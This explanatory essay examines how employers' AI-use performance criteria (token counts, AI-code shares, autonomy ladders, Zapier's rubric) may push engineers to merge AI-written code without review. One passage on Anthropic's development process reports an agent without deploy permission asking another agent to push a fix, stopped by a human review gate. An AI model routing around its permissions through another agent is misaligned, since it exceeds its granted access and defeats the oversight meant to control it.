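# Performance criteria that reward engineers for accepting AI-written code without review

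## Code review, AI coding agents and what it means to trust them

Code review means examining a proposed software change before it is added to a team's shared code. Traditionally, a colleague of the programmer who wrote the change does this. Coding agents now produce a large share of new code. These AI systems write and edit code, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. An engineer who uses one can read all, some or none of its output.

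Many employers now judge engineers partly on how they use AI coding agents, and some use ladders that rank engineers by how much work they hand over. Under some of these criteria, reading the AI's code counts as a lack of trust or a waste of time. Whether that is sensible depends on what purposes the reading served and how much of it agents and other programs can now replace.

### From request to merge

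An engineer at an online shop might ask an agent to make the checkout retry a card payment once if it fails because the connection dropped. The agent searches the existing code, edits a few files, writes some tests, runs them, fixes what fails and drafts a description of the result. The engineer may watch all this or be away from her desk.

The next step is author review, in which the engineer reads what the AI wrote. Often nothing requires her to do this. She can go through the changed lines one by one, try the checkout in a browser without opening the code, read only the agent's description, or submit the change immediately. Company records seldom show what an author read, so these all look the same afterwards.

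When the engineer submits the code, she creates a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that awaits checking (Meta's engineers call it a diff). Tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. No person reads anything at this stage, and if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the request. In automated review, an AI reviewer or other program examines the pull request and posts comments. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, describes how several agents, each with a narrow task, check every new pull request at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Clinton argues that separate agents do not share blind spots, which seems optimistic when the same underlying model wrote the code. This arrangement is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*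 (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

In peer review, a second person examines the changed lines in a pull request, comments, perhaps asks for revisions, and approves. A reviewer can also approve without a written comment, after a careful reading or no reading at all. Someone then merges the pull request, accepting it into the shared code. Some teams require a colleague's approval before the merge, while others let the author merge alone. Anthropic lets programs approve some lower-risk changes, and people then check a sample of those approvals.

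Code counts as unreviewed only if nobody read it at any of these points, which outsiders can rarely establish. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that a person other than the author had reviewed 44% of 268 agent-written pull requests merged by public projects of some size in late July or August 2026. The other 56% lacked peer review, but some of their authors may have read every line.

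That uncertainty is fairly new. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the path of a change at Google before agents existed. An engineer wrote the code, looked over the changed lines next to the results of automatic checks, and sent them to a reviewer, usually just one. The reviewer commented, the engineer responded, and the reviewer approved. The median change was 24 lines long. A team that skipped peer review still had one person who knew the code, because that person had written it, but when an agent writes the code and the team skips review, there may be nobody who knows it.

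### What review is for

Teams review code to find defects, to spread knowledge of the code, and to settle who is responsible for a change. People usually name defects first. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and 44% of each group gave finding defects as their top motive. The researchers then sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors such as a wrong condition, and five of the 570 dealt with security. Improvements to readability and tidiness made up 29%.

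Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions from the same company, with about 15% of comments pointing to a possible defect and at least half concerning how easy the code would be to maintain. The paper weighed these findings against the time reviews took. Developers spent about six hours a week reviewing, and a change waited a median of 24 hours for its approvals.

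Their title is an overstatement. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, from Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments that mention defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. A reviewer who leaves twenty comments, three of them about bugs, may have found all three bugs in the change or only three out of thirty.

One way round the problem is to count the defects that users run into later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* for four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They compared each software component's defects in the six months after release with its review coverage, the share of its changes that had been peer reviewed, while controlling for size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. In one Qt release, their model predicted at least one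 later defect in a typical component once coverage fell below 60%, but coverage had a statistically significant link to defects in only two of the four releases. The quality of participation looked more important. Components with many undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases that the team could test, and in one release the model predicted five extra defects in components where authors had approved 84% or more of the changes themselves.

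These results did not hold up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reran the Qt analysis and repeated it on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review appeared or disappeared depending on small choices about which variables to include, and models without review measures fitted as well or better. When they mapped the relationships between the variables, they found no direct link between review and later defects. Undiscussed changes tended to fall in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. McIntosh, whom they consulted, agreed that review measures probably explain no more than the traditional measures do.

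These results don't show that review does nothing. Both teams compared components within projects that reviewed a great deal (about 90% of the components in one Qt release had full coverage), which left little contrast to measure. A person had presumably written nearly all of the unreviewed changes, so the research compares code that two people had gone through with code that one had. It doesn't cover code that no one had gone through, which nobody had reason to study in 2014.

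The evidence on knowledge is more consistent, though more subjective. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that catching bugs was a bonus. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change, only two said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 called code review at Google valuable. The least satisfied had submitted changes of one word or two lines, or changes that only triggered another process.

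What reviewers learn about the code also helps them find defects. Czerwonka and colleagues found that engineers whose changes were under review judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part. Bacchelli and Bird's programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the deepest understanding of a change. A team that stops reading code may therefore lose little in the first month but find a year later that its reviewers have become much worse at reviewing. This prediction is based on how the reviewers learned, since these studies did not measure the decline directly.

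Researchers have studied responsibility the least. Some of the managers in Bacchelli and Bird's study wanted review so that nobody could secretly slip in changes, and Google requires approval from an owner of the affected code. An approval puts a second person's name on a change. If a program gives the only approval, the only person named is the author, who may not have read the code either. Developers seem to care about this. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) reports that they want AI to flag risky changes but do not want it to merge code or take final accountability.

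### Two meanings of trust

Trust in an AI tool may mean a judgement about its reliability or just a habit of leaving its work alone. Calibrated trust is a judgement, and it means relying on a tool as far as its reliability on the task warrants and checking the rest. Amplifying uses the word for the habit when it writes that a high merge rate with a low review rate means "the agent is trusted to self-merge". Engineers can form that habit without anyone having measured how often the agent is right.

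Suppose the engineer at the online shop asks for a button label to read "Submit" instead of "Send", and then asks for the payment retry. If the label is wrong, someone notices within the hour and fixes it in a minute. The payment retry can charge a customer twice, because a connection sometimes drops after the bank has taken the money but before the shop receives confirmation. The tests will all pass despite this bug if they use a simulated bank that only ever accepts or refuses payments.

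Some rough arithmetic helps here. On grounds of defects alone, reading a change pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a fault which tests and automated review have missed, d the chance that a reader would spot it, L the loss if it reaches users, and c the cost of the reading. Take invented numbers, with p at 1 in 100 for both changes. For the label, let L be $20 and d 0.8: reading saves 16 cents on average and costs perhaps $2 of her time. For the payment code, let L be $50,000 and d 0.5: reading saves $250 and costs $50. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, and calibrated trust still means merging the label unread and reading the payment code. An engineer who never looks does exactly the same thing on Monday. A manager who saw only Monday's work could not tell the two engineers apart.

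The same calculation also justifies less reading as tools improve. If a better agent brings p for payment changes down to 1 in 1,000, reading saves $25, which is less than it costs. Someone who still checks every label line by line also has poorly calibrated trust. The formula leaves out what the reader learns, which may be most of the value of reading.

It is hard to tell which kind of change one has before anybody reads it, and size is a poor guide. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the announcement of an automated reviewer, describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the step at which a service checks who is calling it. The tool marked the change as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone. This example is evidence against approving small changes without review and against assuming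 that a human reader is the safer check.

Clinton describes a more careful way to sort changes, in which Anthropic's staff divide code into tiers by risk and keep strict human approval for entire codebases. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people must approve its comments until it has a track record, and staff try to get malicious changes past it. This procedure comes close to calibrated trust because people test the tool before they rely on it, but Clinton publishes no error rate for the automated approvals. He also reports that, after a model upgrade, an agent without permission to deploy fixes unexpectedly messaged another agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

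### What agents can do in late 2026, and how much they write

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, for tasks each model completes about half the time. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

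Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. This distinction matters for code review because a program can check whether the payment retry runs, but whether a shop should retry without first asking the bank is closer to judgement.

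Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on who is counting and what they count. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code at Anthropic. According to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026), Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google describes that code as approved by engineers, but approval doesn't show how closely they read it.

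Companies that do not build AI models seem to be some way behind. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* bases its figure on developers' own estimates at more than 500 organisations in early 2026. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a later survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, which put the figure at 47% of new code and found that 90% of developers used agents every week. Open-source pull requests can be counted directly, and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents as co-authors on 2% of them in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, across a million repositories. By the end of November, according to Amplifying, 17.5% of all new public pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub carried the mark of a single agent, Claude Code. That figure is a minimum, because much AI-written code carries no mark.

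Clinton says that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but human reading time has not grown to match. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, identify review as the bottleneck after firms adopt agents. Automated reviewers have become useful. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of their tool's findings as incorrect, though that figure doesn't measure the defects the tool misses. Clinton estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third is a real gain, but about two thirds would have got through again.

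People who take software quality seriously have proposed reviewing less. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, written for Google's DORA research programme, suggest that improving automated tests may be more worthwhile than speeding up manual review, and ask whether other techniques could do part of what review does. Artie Shevchenko goes further in InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era*. He would skip peer review for low-risk changes and let code owners merge their own work once an AI reviewer approves it, provided that teams are small and most members are owners. For larger changes, he wants the author to sketch the solution by hand first, let the AI suggest improvements, and then review each accepted suggestion individually.

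## What employers' performance criteria reward

Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Shopify, Amazon, Zapier and Mimecast have all tracked, ranked or judged staff by how they use AI. Their criteria cover how much AI an engineer uses, how much of her code it wrote, how many changes she gets merged, how much work she leaves to agents, and how well she judges the results. No memo or rubric that has emerged from these companies contains an instruction to merge AI-written code unread, but whether reading it hurts an engineer's evaluation depends on which of these criteria her manager uses.

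Meta tried several of them and dropped some within ten months.

### Meta, November 2025 to September 2026

Meta tracked employees' AI use before grading them on it. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) describes usage dashboards and an internal game, "Level Up", that awarded badges for experimenting with the tools. In mid-November 2025, Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Managers would look at how people used AI to get results and whether they built tools that made others more productive. Gale kept figures on individual use out of the 2025 reviews, but employees could describe their AI successes in their self-reviews.

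An engineer who reads everything her agent writes could do well under that memo, because it rewards impact and careful reading can improve results. The guidelines for managers in early 2026 seem to have set two goals that can conflict. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) relays a report that engineering managers judged people partly on whether they used AI to speed up development and improve code quality. Reading the code slows development but can improve quality, so how this engineer was rated would have depended a lot on her manager.

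Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026) describes Checkpoint, a new review system that sorts employees into four categories and multiplies their bonuses accordingly. The bonus for the highest performers is 200% or more, according to Munis's *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (2026).

龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the news site The Information, writes that Meta began requiring engineers to use AI in early 2026. The company also added token use and AI-assisted coding to the hundreds of measures in its performance system. It is unclear how much weight managers gave to either. Some employees concluded that high token use earned good ratings, so they used more tokens to look good, a practice known as tokenmaxxing.

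The best-known example was an unofficial leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", built by a Meta employee. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 token users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". According to Munis, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period. The top user used 281 billion, which would have cost over $1.4 million at list prices. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, made the top 250. The employee took the leaderboard down in April, two days after The Information wrote about it, and Meta said it had not asked for this. Meta also had a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers, which is probably better evidence of how the company saw them.

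Bosworth said of an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens, "this is easy money", and added, "Keep doing it. No limit." He later told staff in a memo that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". 龙 dates the memo to April, while Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, dates it to June. Cornelißen also describes another June memo, sent to about 6,000 employees, that included a warning that internal AI costs were running into billions of dollars and a plan for token budgets from 2027. Concern about money seems to have driven the change in position at least as much as the code did.

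In July, 26 employees sued Meta, which had picked them for layoff in May when it announced cuts of about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report the plaintiffs' central claim that Meta chose whom to dismiss with the help of AI systems, keystroke data, token dashboards and algorithmically assisted rankings, and that people on medical or family leave could not build up the scores. IT Pro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers* quotes the plaintiffs' denial that the layoff list came from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't* adds code commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, to the measures that Meta allegedly used.

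Meta answered that the claims "lack merit" and that people made the decisions. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Judge William Orrick refused a temporary restraining order because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable injury. But he found that they had raised at least "serious questions going to the merits", which is a lower standard than showing that they will probably win. Nobody has yet established that anyone at Meta lost a job because of token counts.

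The suit is about leave and disability, but part of its reasoning also applies to code review. A score that rises only while an employee is prompting an agent doesn't count time she spends at the hospital or reviewing payment code by hand.

On September 1 two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, sent engineers new guidance. They wrote that Meta "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". 龙 reports that they asked managers to consider the quality of an engineer's output, the speed of her work, and the complexity and scope of the problems she takes on. They also removed instructions to use AI for particular tasks. They noted that agents now assisted with 93% of code changes and that adoption was not itself the goal. Because speed is still a criterion, an engineer who reads code slowly can still be rated lower for it, though she can now cite the quality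 of her work.

Meta also changed its wider guidance for employees. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, relays a WIRED report that "usage of AI" was no longer a criterion and that desired outcomes "can be supported by AI or other means". According to Cornelißen, Meta dropped the label "AI Native" too. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told WIRED that the company had always judged employees by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations. Some employees described the change as small but welcome, because they no longer felt pressured to use AI where it didn't help.

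Both accounts could be true. The old guidance may have presented "AI Native" as a goal without any manager entering it on a form. But an employee who found the phrase in performance review guidance had good reason to think it counted.

Some of the pressure remains. While Meta was dropping these criteria, it encouraged but did not require employees to try Hatch, an internal agent that uses more tokens than earlier chatbots and coding tools. Employees told WIRED they expect management still wants to see them handle AI well.

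### Counting tokens

Tokenmaxxing also happened outside Meta. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes an engineer at Microsoft, where internal dashboards showed token use and the percentage of code written by AI. The engineer asked the AI questions already answered in the documentation, had it prototype features nobody intended to build, and used the agent even for work that would have been much faster by hand. The engineer did this only to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI".

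Salesforce gave its engineers a widget that showed their spending next to a minimum, at one point $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. They could also look up any colleague's spending, and many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. Munis reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

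A token count alone only weakly penalises reading code. Agents work unattended, so the engineer at the online shop can read one change while an agent writes the next, and her count keeps rising. She can also ask the agent to explain the payment retry, which uses tokens and may help her find the double charge. At Salesforce she could meet the $170 minimum early in the month and then read as much as she liked.

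A ranking is harder on her because no amount of use is enough. The top user on Meta's leaderboard used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or more than 9 billion a day. Agents reread a lot of text, so most of those tokens would not have been new code. But if only one in a thousand was, that would still be about 37 million characters of code a day, at the usual four characters per token, which is more than anyone could read.

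A lot of tokenmaxxing, however, produces nothing that needs review. A prototype that the engineer throws away wastes money and electricity but puts no unread code into the product. Most of Gergely's examples are like this, though engineers at Meta also blamed outages on careless AI-written code. Token counts are a bad measure of work, but they only partly explain why code goes unread.

Shopify, the e-commerce company, was early to reward AI use and seems to have handled it better than most. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in an April 2025 memo that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. The company also ran a leaderboard celebrating its heaviest token users. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, told Gergely that Shopify has since renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people don't compete to top it. Shopify cuts off anyone's spending if it spikes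 within a day, which has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in its own systems. Thawar asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, so an engineer can explain that she used some of her tokens for checking, which a leaderboard rank would not show.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase used a blunter test. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. The test measured only whether engineers used the tools at all, so an engineer could pass it and still review every line of AI-written code.

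Several companies have since pulled back. Cornelißen reports that Amazon scrapped an internal leaderboard, KiroRank, after developers kept agents busy with pointless tasks. In September 2026, the business software maker Red Hat reportedly capped each developer's tokens at $300 a month. Microsoft has also introduced budget limits, though it still wants to be "AI-first". 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* describes it as one of the last major companies to do so. If automated review and explanations of the code come out of the same $300 as the code itself, engineers have a reason to cut back on checking with AI, while reading the code themselves uses no tokens.

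### The share of code written by AI, and the number of changes

Meta also set team targets for how much code AI should write. The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026) reports that 65% of engineers in the organisation that builds Meta's creative features were to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI. Republic World's *After 700 Layoffs at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg Now Sets Bizarre Targets* dates that goal to mid-2026 and gives others. Core product teams, which work on Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, were to have AI assist with 55% of code changes by late 2025, and a machine-learning group had a target of 50% to 80%.

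Reading AI-written code does not lower an engineer's share of it, but correcting it by hand might. For example, suppose an agent writes a 200-line change to how payments are retried, and an engineer reads it, finds that it charges customers twice, and rewrites 60 lines herself. If Meta's tools count by line, AI has written 70% of the change, which puts her below the 75% mark. She would have stayed at 100% if she had told the agent to make the same correction. The measure therefore doesn't discourage her from looking for mistakes, but it gives her a reason not to fix them by hand. Leaving the fixes to the agent may be harmless when it makes them well, but it also takes away some of the practice that keeps her able to spot mistakes.

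The target for the core product teams avoids this problem, because a change presumably still counts as AI-assisted no matter how much of it the engineer rewrites. These goals also applied to whole groups, and the reports don't show that any individual engineer's rating depended on them, although a manager with a 75% target has an obvious reason to notice which engineers are keeping the team below it.

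Counts of finished work put engineers who read the code at a much greater disadvantage. The Meta plaintiffs allege that the company used commits to rank people, and at least one other company has set a target of doubling merged changes. In a hypothetical case, an engineer needs 20 minutes of her own time to brief an agent and submit its code, and another 20 to read the code properly. In a six-hour working day, she can submit 18 changes unread or 9 that she has read. Peer review creates the same problem for her colleague, because time spent reviewing her changes adds nothing to the colleague's own count.

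These criteria reward engineers for accepting AI-written code without review even when the employer cares about quality, if defects turn up late or are recorded against someone else. A payment bug, for example, isn't counted until a customer complains, and by then the engineer's performance review period may be over.

Speed targets work in much the same way. Vishal Shah, who ran Meta's metaverse products, told staff to "Think 5X, not 5%", according to 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*. In the Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, developers spent about six hours a week on review. Reviewing five times as much code at the same pace would take thirty hours. A team that took Shah's target literally would have had to leave most of its code unread or find a much faster way to check it, though he did not tell anyone to stop reviewing code.

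### Ladders of autonomy

Some frameworks rank engineers by how much they hand over to agents, which comes closest to scoring trust itself. The best known is by Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer who published it in January 2026 with the launch of Gas Town, his open-source program for running many coding agents at once. It has eight stages:

1. The engineer uses little or no AI, perhaps some code completion and an occasional question to a chatbot.
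2. An agent works in a side panel of her code editor and asks permission before it acts.
3. Her trust rises, and she turns the permission requests off.
4. The agent fills most of the screen, and she looks at code mainly to see what it has changed.
5. She leaves the editor for a single agent in a text terminal. The changes scroll by, and she may or may not look at them.
6. She runs three to five agents in parallel.
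7. She manages ten or more by hand.
8. She builds her own program to coordinate them.

On Yegge's ladder, engineers gradually stop reading the code around the middle stages. Yegge doesn't forbid reading it, and an engineer at stage 5 who checks her payment code line by line ranks the same as one who never looks. But she will have trouble reaching stage 7, because ten agents write more than she can read. No stage requires her to know how often her agents are wrong, so in the previous section's terms, the ladder tracks trust as a habit but not calibration.

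Yegge was less guarded in a 2026 interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly. When an audience member asked why programmers should give up their editors, Yegge compared looking at your code to parking in the middle of a Formula One race to inspect the engine while everyone else drives past. "Code is a liquid," he said. "You don't freaking look at it." This argument for speed works only if the cars that keep going are sound. Formula One teams inspect their engines between races, and a software team that follows Yegge's advice still needs some way to check its code. Tests and automated reviewers might be enough for many changes.

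There is no sign that any employer rates engineers by Yegge's eight stages. Similar ladders do exist inside companies. At Meta's Reality Labs, Thomas, in *AI Native Engineering*, presents a maturity model called "Assess and Grow" for moving teams from manual work to work built around AI, and also takes up senior engineers' worries about sloppy code and review fatigue. That model assesses teams. Salesforce has one for individuals, which Mann, in *How Salesforce Built an Agentic Engineering Enablement Strategy*, sets out in four levels:

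- **AI-Assisted:** the engineer stops writing every line herself and works with AI day to day.
- **AI-Validating:** she moves from trusting the AI's output to checking it.
- **AI-Orchestrating:** she designs systems in which several agents work together.
- **AI-Native:** she turns her own way of working into a standard for others.

Salesforce's second level is almost the reverse of Yegge's third, because an engineer advances at Salesforce when she learns that she has to check the agent's actions, and on Yegge's ladder when she stops supervising them. She could meet both criteria by letting an agent run without interruption and then examining the result, but Salesforce makes that examination a condition of advancing. Salesforce doesn't specify how an engineer at the third level, who has several agents working for her, should keep checking their work.

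Mann writes that Salesforce designed the levels "to make growth visible, not to evaluate engineers". The company wanted no scoring system or dashboard, and its coaching guides encourage managers to ask what an engineer's next stage of growth is. That is a sensible way to use levels, but an engineer might still wonder how well her manager separates coaching from the annual review, especially at a company that had a dashboard of everyone's token spending.

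### Criteria that score judgement

Zapier, which makes software for automating office tasks, uses a four-level rubric in hiring. The levels are "Unacceptable", "Capable", "Adoptive" and "Transformative", and new hires must reach at least "Capable". *One year later* (St.Dic, 2026) publishes the rubric in detail.

Zapier rates an engineer unacceptable if she uses AI only for snippets, debugging or summaries and it hasn't changed how she designs, builds, tests or ships software. This would exclude a very good programmer who writes nearly everything by hand, but not one who lets agents write the code and then reads it. To be rated capable, an engineer must use AI regularly across her work, give examples of better quality or speed, and explain where her tools fail. At the adoptive level, Zapier looks for engineers who validate outputs and build "review, testing, or mitigation into the workflow".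 At the top level, engineers restructure code production, review and delivery around AI while maintaining quality, reliability and safety.

Zapier gives explicit credit for checking, though the word "validating" appears one level above the minimum for engineers and at the minimum for data staff. The same rubric lists accountability as a separate component, alongside mindset, strategy and building. Zapier wants people who decide beforehand what a good result looks like, evaluate the output critically and catch errors before they ship. Its slogan is "With AI, you can delegate the work, but not the accountability." In the skills test, assessors watch candidates work with AI and note whether they challenge what it produces. They prefer a rough result with good reasoning to a polished one with no visible process.

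Zapier's rubric is the clearest example of an employer scoring calibrated trust, or something close to it. An assessor who watches an engineer read payment code closely and accept a button label with little checking can see judgement that a token count misses. However, accountability does not strictly require reading, since an engineer can take responsibility for the consequences of code she never opened. The rubric is also for hiring. Zapier's performance expectations for existing staff cover AI use too, but St.Dic does not describe them.

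Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, includes AI in its performance reviews but doesn't reward employees for how much they use it or how much time it saves them. Tim Seamans, the executive in charge of Mimecast's AI programme, says in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) that what counts is "the value they create and how they rethink the work itself". An engineer who saves an hour by using an agent can therefore spend that hour reading the agent's code without giving up anything Mimecast rewards.

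As at Meta, the official criterion at Mimecast is results, but the data managers receive most regularly is about AI use. Custom agents send them regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. A manager who gets these reports each month will find the numbers hard to forget at review time. Employees who earn higher AI certifications also get bigger token allowances. Seamans says those who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend towards a rating below expectations.

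Amazon's latest message is also about judgement, though of a narrower kind. In October 2026, as token consumption surged, the company told its software engineers that not every task needs AI. *Our most prolific engineers* (Kobie, 2026) quotes the company's observation that for its most productive engineers "neither the developer role nor their output is defined by the use of AI". An Amazon engineer can now cite her employer if she wants to write the payment retry by hand. But the message doesn't settle how closely she should read the code when she does use an agent.

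### Does any employer reward leaving code unread?

Only Yegge explicitly tells engineers not to look at code, and he doesn't employ any of these engineers. Where employers' own criteria mention checking, they favour it. Zapier wants people who catch mistakes before release, Salesforce treats validation as a stage of growth, and Meta asks its managers to consider quality. Criteria that explicitly reward accepting unread code therefore look rare, but they may be somewhat more common than they appear, because reporters have seen only fragments of most internal documents and managers can say things in meetings that no company would put in a rubric.

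For the most part, employers imply through what they measure that trusting AI means not reading its code. Tokens, AI-written lines and merged changes are recorded automatically, but an engineer's reading of her agent's code usually isn't. A manager with a dashboard therefore sees the nine changes she submitted and her colleague's eighteen, but not who read the code. She can score lower than her colleague even if nobody at the company thinks reading code is a waste of time.

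## How the criteria change an engineer's reasons to review

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay people when it can measure only part of their work. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expected teachers to drill the basic skills the test covers and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. An engineer whose manager counts merged changes is in much the same position, because that count doesn't measure how carefully she reads the code.

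### Measured and unmeasured work

Suppose an engineer splits her effort between output (e₁), which means briefing agents and getting changes merged, and review (e₂). She gains β₁ from each unit of output and β₂ from each unit of review. β₂ can be above zero even if nobody pays her to review, because she may take pride in sound code or dread being called at night to fix a failure. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assumed that teachers would teach some thinking skills without a bonus for doing so.

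Her effort costs her

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γ·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each further hour on a task more tiring than the last. The term with γ makes the tasks compete. When γ is above zero, the more she does of one, the more the other costs her. She adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so β₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and β₂ = e₂ + γe₁. (Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for many cost functions, and this is a simple one.) Solving the two equations for review gives

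e₂ = (β₂ − γβ₁) / (1 − γ²)

Let γ be 0.5 and β₂, the reward for review, be 0.4. If the reward for output is also 0.4, the engineer's effort on review is 0.27. That effort falls to 0.13 when the reward for output rises to 0.6, and to zero when it reaches 0.8, even though the reward for review hasn't changed. Her total effort rises from 0.53 to 0.80 over that range, and her manager's dashboard shows more merged changes.

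An AI agent can double the reward for an hour spent producing code without any change to the criteria. If a manager gives the same credit for each merged change as in 2022, and an agent lets an engineer submit twice as many changes in an hour, that hour gets her twice the credit. Counting merged changes did little harm when engineers typed their own code, but it could now lead them to stop reviewing code altogether.

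The effect on review depends on γ. If γ were zero, review would stay at 0.4 whatever the employer paid for output. If it were negative, say −0.2, the same rise in the reward for output would increase review from 0.50 to 0.58, because each task would make the other easier. γ could be negative, since an engineer who has read the payment code can brief her agents better. But that benefit comes later, while the reading takes up her time now, so γ is probably positive over a single rating period.

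Holmstrom and Milgrom propose weakening the reward for the measured task. They find that a fixed wage with no bonus is best for some jobs, even when the employer can measure part of the work well. They show this for a builder whose speed the homeowner can measure but whose attention to detail she can't. Their proof assumes that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, which fits some payment code but not a button label.

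### One decision, with numbers

In practice an engineer decides change by change whether to read. The rule from the first section applies here too: reading pays when p × d × L > c. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. A change contains a defect with probability p, reading it catches half of such defects, a missed defect costs the firm $20,000, and reading takes about an hour, which costs $120. The firm gains from review when

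p × 0.5 × $20,000 > $120

or when p exceeds 1.2%.

The engineer bears perhaps a tenth of the loss, through her bonus, her reputation and her share of the repair work. The hour still costs her $120, because she could have spent it on work that her manager counts. Reading is worth it to her only when p × 0.5 × $2,000 exceeds $120, so her threshold for p is 12%. If being seen to review looks slow or distrustful and costs her a further $80 through lower ratings, the benefit must exceed $200 and the threshold rises to 20%.

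When the chance of a defect is between 1.2% and 20%, the firm wants a review that the engineer has good reason to skip. At 5%, a review is worth $500 to the firm and costs it $120, but it is worth $50 to the engineer and costs her $200. She therefore merges the change unread, which leaves the firm $380 worse off on average. She may already know that the chance is 5%, so training her to judge the agent better won't help.

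Below 1.2%, the conflict disappears. At 0.5%, reading the code saves the firm $50 but costs $120, so an engineer who skips it is doing what her employer should want. A manager who tells her to skip it is also right, unless reading the code would have taught her something valuable.

When a missed defect costs more, both thresholds for review fall together, so a gap remains between them. If a missed defect costs $200,000, the firm wants code reviewed when the chance of a defect is above 0.12%, but the engineer, with no ratings penalty, reads it only when the chance is above 1.2%.

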